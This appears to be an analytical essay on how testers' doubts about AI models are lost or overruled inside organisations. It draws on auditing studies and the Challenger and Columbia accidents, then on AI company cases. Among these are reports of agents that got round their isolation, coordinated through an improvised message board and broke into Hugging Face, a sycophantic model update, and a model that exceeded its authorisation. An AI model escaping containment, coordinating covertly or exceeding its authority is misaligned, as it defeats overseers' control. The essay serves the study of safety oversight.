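Suppose V is 100, C is 1, p is 3 per cent and q is one half. The left side is 1.5, which is more than C, so she speaks. She would stay silent if fear raised C to 2, past experience lowered q to a quarter, or a closer look at the logs lowered p to 1 per cent. Reassurance would help only in the first case. In the last case, silence may be a mistake even if she has read the evidence correctly, because given the earlier losses and a superior who judges perfectly, the company would want to hear of any risk above 0.5 per cent.

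The audit experiments don't fully separate these explanations. An unreliable source makes an issue more ambiguous but also less likely to be real, so some of the 10-point drop in comfort may be a sensible response to weaker evidence. The later version reduces this problem by only calling the information ambiguous, but participants may still have taken "ambiguous" to mean "probably nothing". A cleaner experiment would tell every participant the same probability that the issue was real and vary only how ambiguous the evidence was.

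People sometimes keep quiet about serious problems, not just weak findings. In interviews that Kadous and colleagues cite, former audit interns recalled team members who had kept quiet about misstatements that turned out to be material, and about a message accusing a client's financial controller of fraud. People remember dramatic cases best, so these accounts don't show how often people withhold something serious.

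There is evidence that people hold back doubts both because they fear the consequences of speaking up and because they expect it to change nothing. *Employee voice and silence in auditing firms* compares the views of 20 trainees and eight managers or partners at six large firms in Ireland. The trainees tended to keep quiet about workplace problems, some out of fear (quiescent silence) and some out of resignation (acquiescent silence). The managers said they were willing to act on suggestions for improving the business. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, in which feeling powerless was a key factor in silence. This finding fits either explanation, because someone with little power may expect both to be ignored and to be punished.

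Employees may also be wrong about the danger of speaking up. Nelson and Proell (2018), in *Is Silence Golden?*, surveyed audit teams and found that auditors who spoke up received higher performance evaluations, though perhaps this is because better auditors speak up more. Kadous and colleagues, however, cite the same research, which also includes three experiments, as evidence that auditors can receive negative evaluations for raising issues. *It's Not Only What You Say* reports that audit seniors gave higher ratings to staff who raised issues assertively, and were more inclined to follow up on those issues. The staff preferred a more passive style and thought assertiveness was risky. A tester who mentions the three failures apologetically to protect herself may therefore lower both her rating and the chance that anyone reads the logs.

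An AI company could learn more by changing C and q separately. It could let some testers raise doubts anonymously, and have others sign theirs but promise that someone outside the launch team will examine each doubt and reply in writing. The anonymous group should raise more doubts than the other if fear is the main obstacle, and fewer if futility is. The comparison would be imperfect, because colleagues can often guess who wrote an anonymous note, and a promise to reply may also make people feel safer. A third group given both anonymity and the promised review would show whether fear and futility each hold back some doubts.

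A company could check whether testers keep quiet because their findings are weak. Before deciding whether to report a result, testers would privately record the probability that it reflects a real problem. If the unreported results mostly have probabilities near zero, and independent reviewers who read the same logs agree, the testers are probably using sound judgment. If testers put many unreported results at 5 or 10 per cent, something else is stopping them. They may be afraid, or they may correctly believe that nobody will act. Some former AI company staff say that nobody acted when they raised doubts. Encouraging testers in that position to speak up would expose them to personal repercussions without making any model safer, unless their superiors also became more willing to act.

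## How do warnings lose force on the way up?

A tester may report her doubts, yet the people who decide may never hear of them. In *Organizations* (1993, first published in 1958), March and Simon call one cause of this "uncertainty absorption". Someone draws a conclusion from the evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The next person can't check it, so she has to rely on it.

The messages below are invented. They concern a company that requires stronger safeguards once a model succeeds in at least 25 per cent of its attempts at a certain hacking task.

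| From and to | Message |
|---|---|
| Tester to team lead | "3 of 20 runs succeeded and we may have under-elicited." |
| Team lead to head of testing | "Success rate 15 per cent, threshold 25. Elicitation could be better." |
| Head of testing to safety committee | "15 per cent, against a threshold of 25." |
| Safety committee to chief executive | "Below threshold." |

Each message is an honest and fair summary of the one before, but the second leaves out the number of runs and the third leaves out the doubt about elicitation. Three successes in 20 runs are consistent with a true success rate of about 5 to 36 per cent, even before allowing for weak elicitation. The chief executive can't tell this result from one in which none of 200 runs succeeded.

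A caveat can disappear even if most people are careful. If three people pass the result on in turn, and each independently keeps the caveat 70 per cent of the time, it reaches the chief executive only 34 per cent of the time (0.7³). An AI system that summarises the report can also omit the caveat.

Lost caveats also waste superiors' time. Suppose ten models arrive labelled "below threshold". Nine had clean results and a 0.2 per cent chance each of being unsafe, while the tenth had a doubtful result and a 15 per cent chance. Using the company's earlier losses (1,000 for a missed hazard and 5 for a review that always finds the truth), reviewing only the tenth gives an average loss of 23. A superior who sees ten identical labels can't pick it out, so her best choice is to review all ten, for a loss of 50. If she trusts the labels and reviews none, the average loss is 168.

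Some detail has to be left out as results move up, because a chief executive can't read every log. A short message can still include the number of test runs and the main doubt about the result.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how a warning failed to reach the people who approved the launch. The warning was about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the joints of the booster rockets. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work.

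On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch time would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). The engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would take too long to seal a joint.

Their evidence was ambiguous. After the launch at 53°F, inspectors had found blackened grease between the seals, a sign that gas had got past the first one. But gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the parts, argued that the damage on the colder launch was much worse. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how well the seals sprang back into shape when cold.

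In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53 degrees. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, rejected the reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled", but added that he wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection. Thiokol then asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about 30 minutes.

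During the break, Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until each felt that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his "management hat". Four managers then made the decision. Thiokol rejoined the call, said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

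The warning had already begun to weaken before that call. In a shorter call at 5:45 pm, Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. But Reinartz heard the same presentation as a set of questions to look into. He later confirmed to the Commission that he had made the decision not to escalate.

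Around 11:30 pm, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea, but they didn't mention the argument over the seals. Mulloy testified that his level of management had resolved the issue and that the launch violated no written criterion. At 5 am, Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the weather but that everyone now agreed there was no problem. He also saw Thiokol's signed recommendation. He said afterwards that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. Jesse Moore, the official at the top of the launch chain, hadn't heard about the argument at all.

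These men testified after a disaster and had reason to present themselves well, but their accounts agree on what was reported to their superiors. By morning, a dispute among engineers was being treated as resolved. More of the warning was lost here than in the invented chain, where each person shortened the message but still passed it on.

### Who has to prove what

Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night it had to prove that they weren't. Boisjoly told the Commission that a colleague had summed up the meeting as one where they had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund, who changed his recommendation, said he had looked for a way to prove that the motor wouldn't work, failed to find one, and realised only days later that the roles had switched.

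Nobody could have met the demand to prove that the seals would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of them held that morning, so such a proof would have been wrong. Boisjoly had instead claimed, correctly, that the cold made failure more likely.

In the invented hacking test, the burden of proof decides the outcome for most of the scores a tester might plausibly see. With 20 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval lies wholly below the 25 per cent threshold only if the model succeeds at most once, and wholly above it only if the model succeeds at least nine times. A score from two to eight doesn't establish which side of the threshold the model is on. Three successes would therefore lead to stronger safeguards if the developers must prove that the model is below the threshold, but to a release if the tester must prove that it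 is above. Unless the company's rules fix in advance who has to prove what, a superior can change the decision by shifting the burden of proof, without disputing any of the figures.

Marshall's managers had some reason to challenge Thiokol. Mulloy said that the shuttle had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joints, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. He feared that a 53-degree limit might rule out launching until April. The engineers had little evidence for that exact figure, but this did not show that launching at 26 degrees was safe. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, said that night that he could see why NASA questioned the 53-degree limit, but not how it could accept a launch below 40 degrees, the lowest temperature at which, as he understood it, the motor had been qualified.

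### When a warning sign becomes routine

Marshall was confident partly because earlier flights had come back despite damaged seals. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the "normalization of deviance". People see an anomaly, find a reason to accept it, and become more confident each time nothing terrible follows. Warnings can lose force this way even when no caveat is dropped on the way up, because a normalised anomaly can appear in every report without alarming anyone.

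The O-rings were not designed to erode. After a back-up seal eroded in 1985, NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of the constraint or the waivers. The booster project also didn't class erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that tracked anomalies from flight to flight. Aldrich found that later entries in the flight review papers just recorded another instance that was "not of concern". According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the Commission found that managers had come to see the seal problems as "unavoidable and an acceptable flight risk".

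In an appendix to the Commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman rejected one of the reasons for accepting the damage. On an earlier flight, a ring had eroded to a third of the depth at which rings failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The crack shows that the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

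He also found standards slipping in the main engines. At first, a turbine blade could fly only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. Later NASA let blades run up to the shortest time at which inspectors had found a crack, and counted only a broken blade as a failure. An AI company's standards could slip in the same way if its testers kept filing some odd behaviour as a known issue, or if it moved a threshold each time a model came close to it.

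Feynman collected estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers said about 1 in 100 and managers about 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. About 1 in 25 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, and Feynman thought special care might at best reduce the failure rate to somewhat below 1 in 100.

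The 24 successful flights couldn't settle this disagreement. If 1 flight in 100 failed, as the engineers estimated, there would still be a 79 per cent chance of 24 successes in a row (0.99²⁴). So the record was almost as likely under their estimate as under the managers'. NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, which is much closer to the engineers' figure.

The engineers didn't all agree either. For failures caused by the main engines, Marshall's engineers estimated 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000. Someone who makes the engine may be as optimistic as someone who manages it, so a company can't assume that the lowest-ranking person always has the most realistic estimate. Still, the managers' figure was far below what their own engineers told Feynman, and managers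 who believed it would want strong proof before they stopped a launch.

### The pictures nobody took of Columbia

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit its left wing 82 seconds after launch. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth 16 days later, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a history similar to that of the O-rings. The original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, but photographs show foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Staff came to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, another shuttle's tank lost a large piece of foam from the same fitting. Managers declined to class the loss as an in-flight anomaly, a classification that would have required NASA to resolve it before the next launch. They asked for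 an explanation but let the deadline slip until after Columbia's planned return.

Engineers saw the strike on film the day after the launch, but couldn't tell exactly where the foam had hit. Analysts used a computer model that earlier researchers had checked only against debris of up to three cubic inches, and the foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. The model predicted damage deeper than the protective tiles. The analysts discounted this result because the model usually overestimated damage and didn't account for the stronger inner layer of each tile. Those assumptions may have been sensible, but nobody fully explained them to the mission's managers. The uncertainty therefore began to disappear among the analysts, before any manager could leave it out.

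The engineers wanted the military to take pictures of the wing, and three requests went up by different informal routes. The head of the group that studied launch film asked a manager at the launch site. A contractor's manager phoned another official. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team analysing the strike, wrote to his own engineering department that without better images it would be hard "to even bound the problem". His team had avoided the usual route through the mission's managers, largely because those managers had taken no part in its work. The Board thinks this was one reason the managers saw the request as something engineers would like rather than something the mission needed.

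Two officials nonetheless contacted the Defense Department. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, then asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. None knew of one, and she never asked the team studying the strike. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

The search for a requirement reversed the burden of proof again. To show that they needed pictures, the engineers would have had to show that the damage might be serious, but they wanted the pictures to find that out. An AI tester who feels she needs solid data before she can ask for more test runs faces the same problem.

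### Did managers override the engineers, or did everyone follow the rules?

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views and "to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them. NASA's own history of Marshall, *Power to Explore*, says the Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident.

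Vaughan challenged it in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the disaster. She argued that the managers broke no rules that night. In her account, engineers and managers had accepted the seal damage together over several years, each time through approved procedures. In NASA's culture, anyone who wanted to change an established judgment also needed numbers, and Boisjoly didn't have them.

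Some of the testimony supports her. Boisjoly himself had accepted flying with the seals under normal conditions, and one chart he showed that night gave the reasons. He told the Commission that managers were entitled to hear an engineer's views and then decide. Hardy said the teleconference was much like earlier discussions of flight problems, and Lund and Mason remembered the managers' final review as calm and rational. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board likewise found that managers and engineers had both deferred to "layered and cumbersome regulations rather than the fundamentals of safety".

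Other testimony fits the Commission's view better. Boisjoly felt his managers were under great pressure to launch. Lund said he had never heard such things from Marshall before, which suggests the meeting was unusual. Lovingood saw a reason to alert Aldrich that evening, so someone who knew the rules could still have chosen to tell him.

The two explanations may be compatible. Mulloy thought the rules let him settle the question at his own level, while Aldrich thought they required critical problems to go to him. When a rule can be read two ways, a superior under pressure can choose the convenient reading and sincerely believe he is following procedure. Protecting people who speak up would have done little for Boisjoly, who spoke up repeatedly. A rule requiring that any "no" from the engineers reach Aldrich, even one they later withdrew, might have done more.

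The comparison with AI companies has limits. Thiokol was a supplier trying to please a customer, whereas AI testers usually work for the company that wants the release. Companies can also withdraw or restrict many models after release, which was impossible with a shuttle once its boosters had lit. This makes some risks more acceptable, unless the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or the model has already done serious damage. Finally, a near miss with an AI system may leave no trace comparable to the visible soot on the returned boosters.

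### Judging an ignored warning afterwards

Readers of accident reports know which warning turned out to be right. In experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had ended considered that ending more predictable than other people did, even when he asked them to ignore the outcome. In the experiments on auditors described earlier, supervisors likewise rated the same investigation higher when it happened to find an error.

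Many warnings come before launches that go well. Suppose engineers raise a serious doubt before 20 of 100 launches, and one of those 20 ends in disaster. Investigators will find that someone warned of it, but a manager who hears one of these doubts before a launch knows only that about one in 20 is followed by a disaster. On actual shuttle flights, foam broke off the same fitting at least seven times, and six of those flights landed safely.

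This doesn't excuse the managers. A 5 per cent chance of losing a crew would justify waiting a day, and on the afternoon before Challenger's launch Thiokol had first suggested waiting until noon or later. A decision to fly was reasonable if, given what people knew then, avoiding a delay or another test was worth the risk. Managers who treated each safe landing as proof that flying had been reasonable were also judging decisions by their outcomes.

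Photographing Columbia in orbit passes this test more easily than cancelling a launch would. It would have required changing the shuttle's position and interrupting some experiments, and the pictures might have shown the engineers where to look. Hal Gehman, who chaired the Board, told Congress that nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome, but that he was still unhappy with how NASA had made the decision (Furniss, 2003).

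An AI company can only learn how much weight its testers' warnings deserve if it records all of them, including those it overruled before releases that caused no trouble. Outsiders rarely see such records and hear mostly about warnings that somebody later chose to make public.

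## What has happened to uncertain results inside AI companies?

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Six weeks earlier, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had escaped from a hacking test inside the company and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. The report describes three points before the incident at which staff had noticed trouble but OpenAI had not acted in time. As admissions, these are stronger evidence than complaints from unnamed employees, although OpenAI chose what to include.

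### Three chances to stop

OpenAI meant many of these agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. In May some of them started leaving notes for each other on an internal server that supplied software, and by 26 May agents had also reached the internet. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not disclosed which team it was, whom the team told or what it decided.

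On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

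Late on 4 July the server failed under the agents' traffic. This time responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes it knew about, withdrew the shared credential that the agents had exploited, and rebuilt the server. OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

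The leaders responsible for handling the July incident did not know that the message board existed, or understand what the agents' communication meant, although at least two groups of staff had already seen the board. OpenAI hasn't explained where the information stopped, so it is unclear whether someone failed to report it or reported it to someone who didn't pass it on.

That gap affected the choice they faced. Fixing the security flaw and carrying on was reasonable for someone who knew only about the break-in. Anyone who knew about the message board would also have known that agents had spent weeks getting round their isolation and sharing what they learned. Some of the agents that escaped in July had trained during those weeks, and repairing the server did not change what they had learned to do.

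OpenAI hasn't published why the on-call staff let the test run, but they could have read the activity as harmless. The test asked agents to hack, so a port sweep may have looked like part of the task. OpenAI trains some agents to work together and doesn't regard communication between them as a problem in itself. It also sees a great deal of cheating in training and patches most of it. Staff used to all this could have treated the notes as one more trick, much as NASA's managers came to see damaged seals as routine. The forbidden internet access in May is harder to explain this way, because it was clear without interpreting a score that agents had crossed a boundary, and only the importance of the violation was uncertain.

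With the losses from the earlier example and a superior who judges perfectly, the on-call staff should have escalated unless they were at least 99.5 per cent sure that the activity was harmless. Whether their decision was reasonable also depends on how many similar alerts they had handled that spring, which OpenAI hasn't published. If there were 50 and only this one led to harm, the rate was 2 per cent, four times the level at which escalating becomes worthwhile. If there were 1,000, the rate was 0.1 per cent, and letting the test run would be much easier to defend.

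Outsiders have not examined these decisions. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked the two research groups that investigated the attack to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. By then the tests had already restarted.

### "Could" or "should"?

OpenAI published two different judgments of its staff's response on the same day. According to the technical report, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". According to the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the same signals "should have triggered an earlier response". By writing "should", OpenAI conceded that it was a mistake not to act earlier, rather than only that staff had enough information to do so.

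In the blog post, OpenAI also admits that weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs" contributed to the incident. But much of the press quoted the milder sentence, including Forlini, Axios in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and The Next Web in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The Next Web called the company's verdict "careful".

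OpenAI hasn't explained the different wording, which may be an accident of drafting, but the difference matters for what the company does next. Better alarms might be enough if staff merely could have acted, but if they should have acted on what they already knew, OpenAI also has to find out why they didn't. It has announced clearer rules on when to escalate and who can stop a run, which suggests it takes the second view at least partly seriously.

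### E-mails about monitoring

The signals of May and June apparently never reached the right people, but another warning went directly to senior executives. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, September 2026) that two employees had e-mailed the executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The newspaper saw the messages.

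According to the full article, which DT Next republished, executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. They also said that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that superiors had brushed them aside or acted too slowly. This part is an allegation by people who would not give their names. The article also discloses that the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright.

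An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them, and recognises that it needs to move faster. In his published comments, he didn't say whether executives gave the answer the employees describe.

OpenAI's own account suggests the employees' warning was well founded. Before July, the company already used systems that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the hacking tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The employees had complained about this kind of gap, though the article doesn't establish that they meant these tests.

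The executives' reported answer also shows how people can settle a question because of a deadline, without disputing the evidence. They compared a definite delay with an uncertain harm that nobody seems to have estimated, and did not argue that the monitoring was good enough.

Outsiders also had trouble getting their reports dealt with. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst, told the newspaper that his team's report of a serious flaw in ChatGPT stalled in OpenAI's official reporting programme until he contacted friends at the company and its head of security, who responded well. Columbia's engineers had also used informal routes to ask for pictures of the wing. A junior tester may not have the contacts these routes depend on.

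### When the testers had only a feeling

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is a better example of an ambiguous result than the Hugging Face case, which involved clear breaches of the rules. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

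OpenAI explained the decision in a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version had done well in standard evaluations, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. But some of the expert testers who try each model by hand had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and none of them explicitly named sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process didn't test for. The company had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

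In this case, the testers' doubts reached the people who decided, but those people weighed them wrongly against the numbers. A trial that measures whether users like a model cannot detect a fault that users like, at least at first. A trial with ten times as many users would have measured their approval more precisely but still missed the fault.

A hypothetical calculation shows how little the good numbers should have reassured anyone. Suppose that 5 per cent of updates have a serious fault of a kind the company doesn't test for. Expert testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of these faulty updates and 15 per cent of sound ones, so their unease multiplies the odds of a fault by four. The numbers look good for 90 per cent of sound updates, but also for 80 per cent of faulty ones, because no test measures the fault. If the testers are uneasy, the probability of a fault is about 17 per cent, and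 good numbers lower it only to about 16 per cent.

The calculation assumes that testers' unease is informative. If they feel uneasy about almost every change in style, their superiors can learn very little from it, and OpenAI would have needed to know how often the testers had been right before. It could also have asked them to take a few more days to find out what bothered them. Like Boisjoly on the eve of the Challenger launch, they had a concern they could not yet quantify, and their superiors, facing a deadline, treated the lack of numbers as a reason to go ahead.

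### Asking the staff whether a threshold has fallen

Anthropic has used its employees' impressions more formally. When it tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model scored so well on most of its automated tests of research ability that they could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold. According to the model's system card, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. It asked 16 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools, and reported that none believed it could.

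Anthropic reached that count after a second round of questions. Several respondents' first answers had suggested that the model was already good enough or soon would be. After asking what they meant, Anthropic concluded that they had been thinking of an easier threshold or were more pessimistic on reflection.

It made sense to follow up, because the question was complicated and people can misread it. But following up only with those who said yes can lower the total and never raise it. Suppose four of the 16 believe the model is good enough and 12 don't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Six people then say yes, three of them by mistake. If the company follows up with those six, it corrects the three mistakes and ends with a total of three. Following up with all 16 would also find the believer who said no by mistake, giving the correct total of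 four.

Respondents may also notice which answers lead to more questions. When the people running the assessment tell an employee that her answer is surprising, she learns something about what they expect, like the subordinate in Prendergast's theory of yes-men. If she then changes her answer, a reader of the card can't tell whether she had good reasons. She is also judging her employer's product and may own shares in the company.

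Anthropic surveyed 18 people for its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the surrounding tools. Anthropic wrote that it suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as it had in the previous survey, but that it had not done so this time. Publishing the raw answers along with that suspicion is closer to real escalation, since readers can see the disagreement and decide how much to discount it.

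Even a perfectly run survey of this size would leave much uncertain. If one in ten of the staff who know the model well believed it had reached the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁶). A larger sample would reduce this uncertainty, but it would not solve the problem of people understanding the question in different ways.

### A recommendation that went missing at Google

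In the GPT-4o case, the doubts were apparently passed up unchanged, but in an older, disputed case, a superior reportedly changed a finding before passing it on. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (The New York Times, 2023) reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had recommended against the imminent release of Bard, its chatbot. According to two people familiar with the process, the director of their group removed the recommendation from the document and played down the risks. Google released Bard in March 2023.

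The director disputed this description. She told the newspaper that reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to go ahead, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks to the document. In a statement to Bloomberg the same month, she said she had then passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch.

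Both sides seem to agree that the recommendation did not reach the leaders in its original form, but they disagree about whether it belonged in the document. If the director's account is right, the leaders received a longer list of risks than the reviewers had written. They still didn't learn that the two people who had examined the product most closely thought it unready. Without a recommendation, readers of a list of risks have to guess how serious the risks are. The director could have sent both, with her own objections next to the reviewers' advice.

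The case is weak evidence of deliberate suppression, because the allegation came from unnamed sources and was denied. It also involved a chatbot that made things up and gave bad advice, which is a small harm compared with what companies test for now.

### Leaving, or having to leave

People whose concerns lead to no action can resign. David Robinson left OpenAI in late September 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches, so he worked at the stage where test results become an official summary. He explained his resignation in an Atlantic essay that the blog thezvi quotes at length.

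Robinson argued that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough, and that new rules won't fix this without a change of culture. He wanted the companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience in aircraft or reactor safety. He also thinks care alone would not be enough, because nobody yet knows how to make more capable models behave safely when no one is watching.

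Some of his colleagues accepted much of this. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the critique "substantial and correct", and wrote that safety practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer sufficient. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted helping to popularise "iterative deployment", the idea of releasing models step by step and learning from their use. In his view it had become an excuse for sloppiness, because companies released products with known flaws. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" disagreed. He thought iterative deployment had been a great success, and that if the industry now learned that further scaling was too dangerous, it would have learned this by releasing models.

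In the passages quoted from the essay, Robinson criticises OpenAI's habits but doesn't name a test result that a superior suppressed, so the passages are better evidence about working conditions than about any one decision. Achiam's agreement makes them more credible, because he still worked at the company and had little to gain from agreeing.

OpenAI dismissed three other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the same time. In its first statement, on 1 October, the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). A week later the three published a letter to the company's oversight bodies, including its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. They feared that OpenAI's internal and public statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues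 afraid to speak.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the evaluation group that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that his superiors told him, only in conversation, that they were dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. They gave no details of what he had said or when. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes or summarises all three researchers' statements.

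OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They wrote that an investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for doing so. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company did not say more specifically what the three had done.

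Outsiders can't determine who is right. A company has good reasons to dismiss people who leak secrets and to keep personnel matters private. It could also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of critics, because almost anyone who works with outside evaluators handles confidential information every day.

For remaining staff who accept the researchers' version, the dismissals raise C in the earlier inequality, the personal harm they expect from speaking up. Even those who accept OpenAI's version may become more cautious, because they don't know what their colleagues did to break the rules. A tester who wants to show METR a doubtful log might then decide not to risk it. OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing the three individuals by publishing examples of what staff may and may not share.

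In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some staff thought the problems were solvable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profits first.

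Mills also quotes the companies' answers. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the article names none of the employees and contains no reply from executives to the claim about profits.

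People who are worried are more likely to talk to a reporter, so we can't tell from two dozen sources what share of the staff agrees with them. The article also doesn't describe a case in which executives approved a model against its testers' advice. It does suggest that staff were arguing about these questions openly inside the companies, which differs from the silence found among auditors. Those who spoke to the reporter may have expected the internal argument to change nothing, or they may have wanted the public to hear it.

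One option in that debate was to keep the strongest models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports this objection, since the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A tester who escalates a doubt before a public launch may therefore still be too late.

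### The release that OpenAI called off

In late September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It made this decision because its own researchers had raised security concerns, according to DT Next's text of the New York Times article. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had planned the release for October and that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. In this case, management believed the staff who reported a problem and gave up the launch.

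The circumstances made this easier than usual. OpenAI had spent the summer explaining one escape. A week before the announcement, it had disclosed that another model had got past new safeguards and onto the internet, and it had paused training of its most advanced models. Superiors were therefore ready to believe concerns raised in those weeks. They also had more to lose themselves, since a third escape would have been hard to defend after a warning from their own researchers.

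In the inequality, q, the chance that a superior acts on a warning, had risen sharply, and C had probably fallen. The employees who sent their e-mails months earlier faced a lower q, even if their evidence was just as good. The finding about GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been fairly clear. A model that repeatedly exceeds its authority has failed the test, but a tester with three doubtful failures still has to argue that they matter. The decision therefore shows that OpenAI's executives can put a finding ahead of a launch date, but it is weaker evidence of how they would treat an uncertain result at a quieter time.

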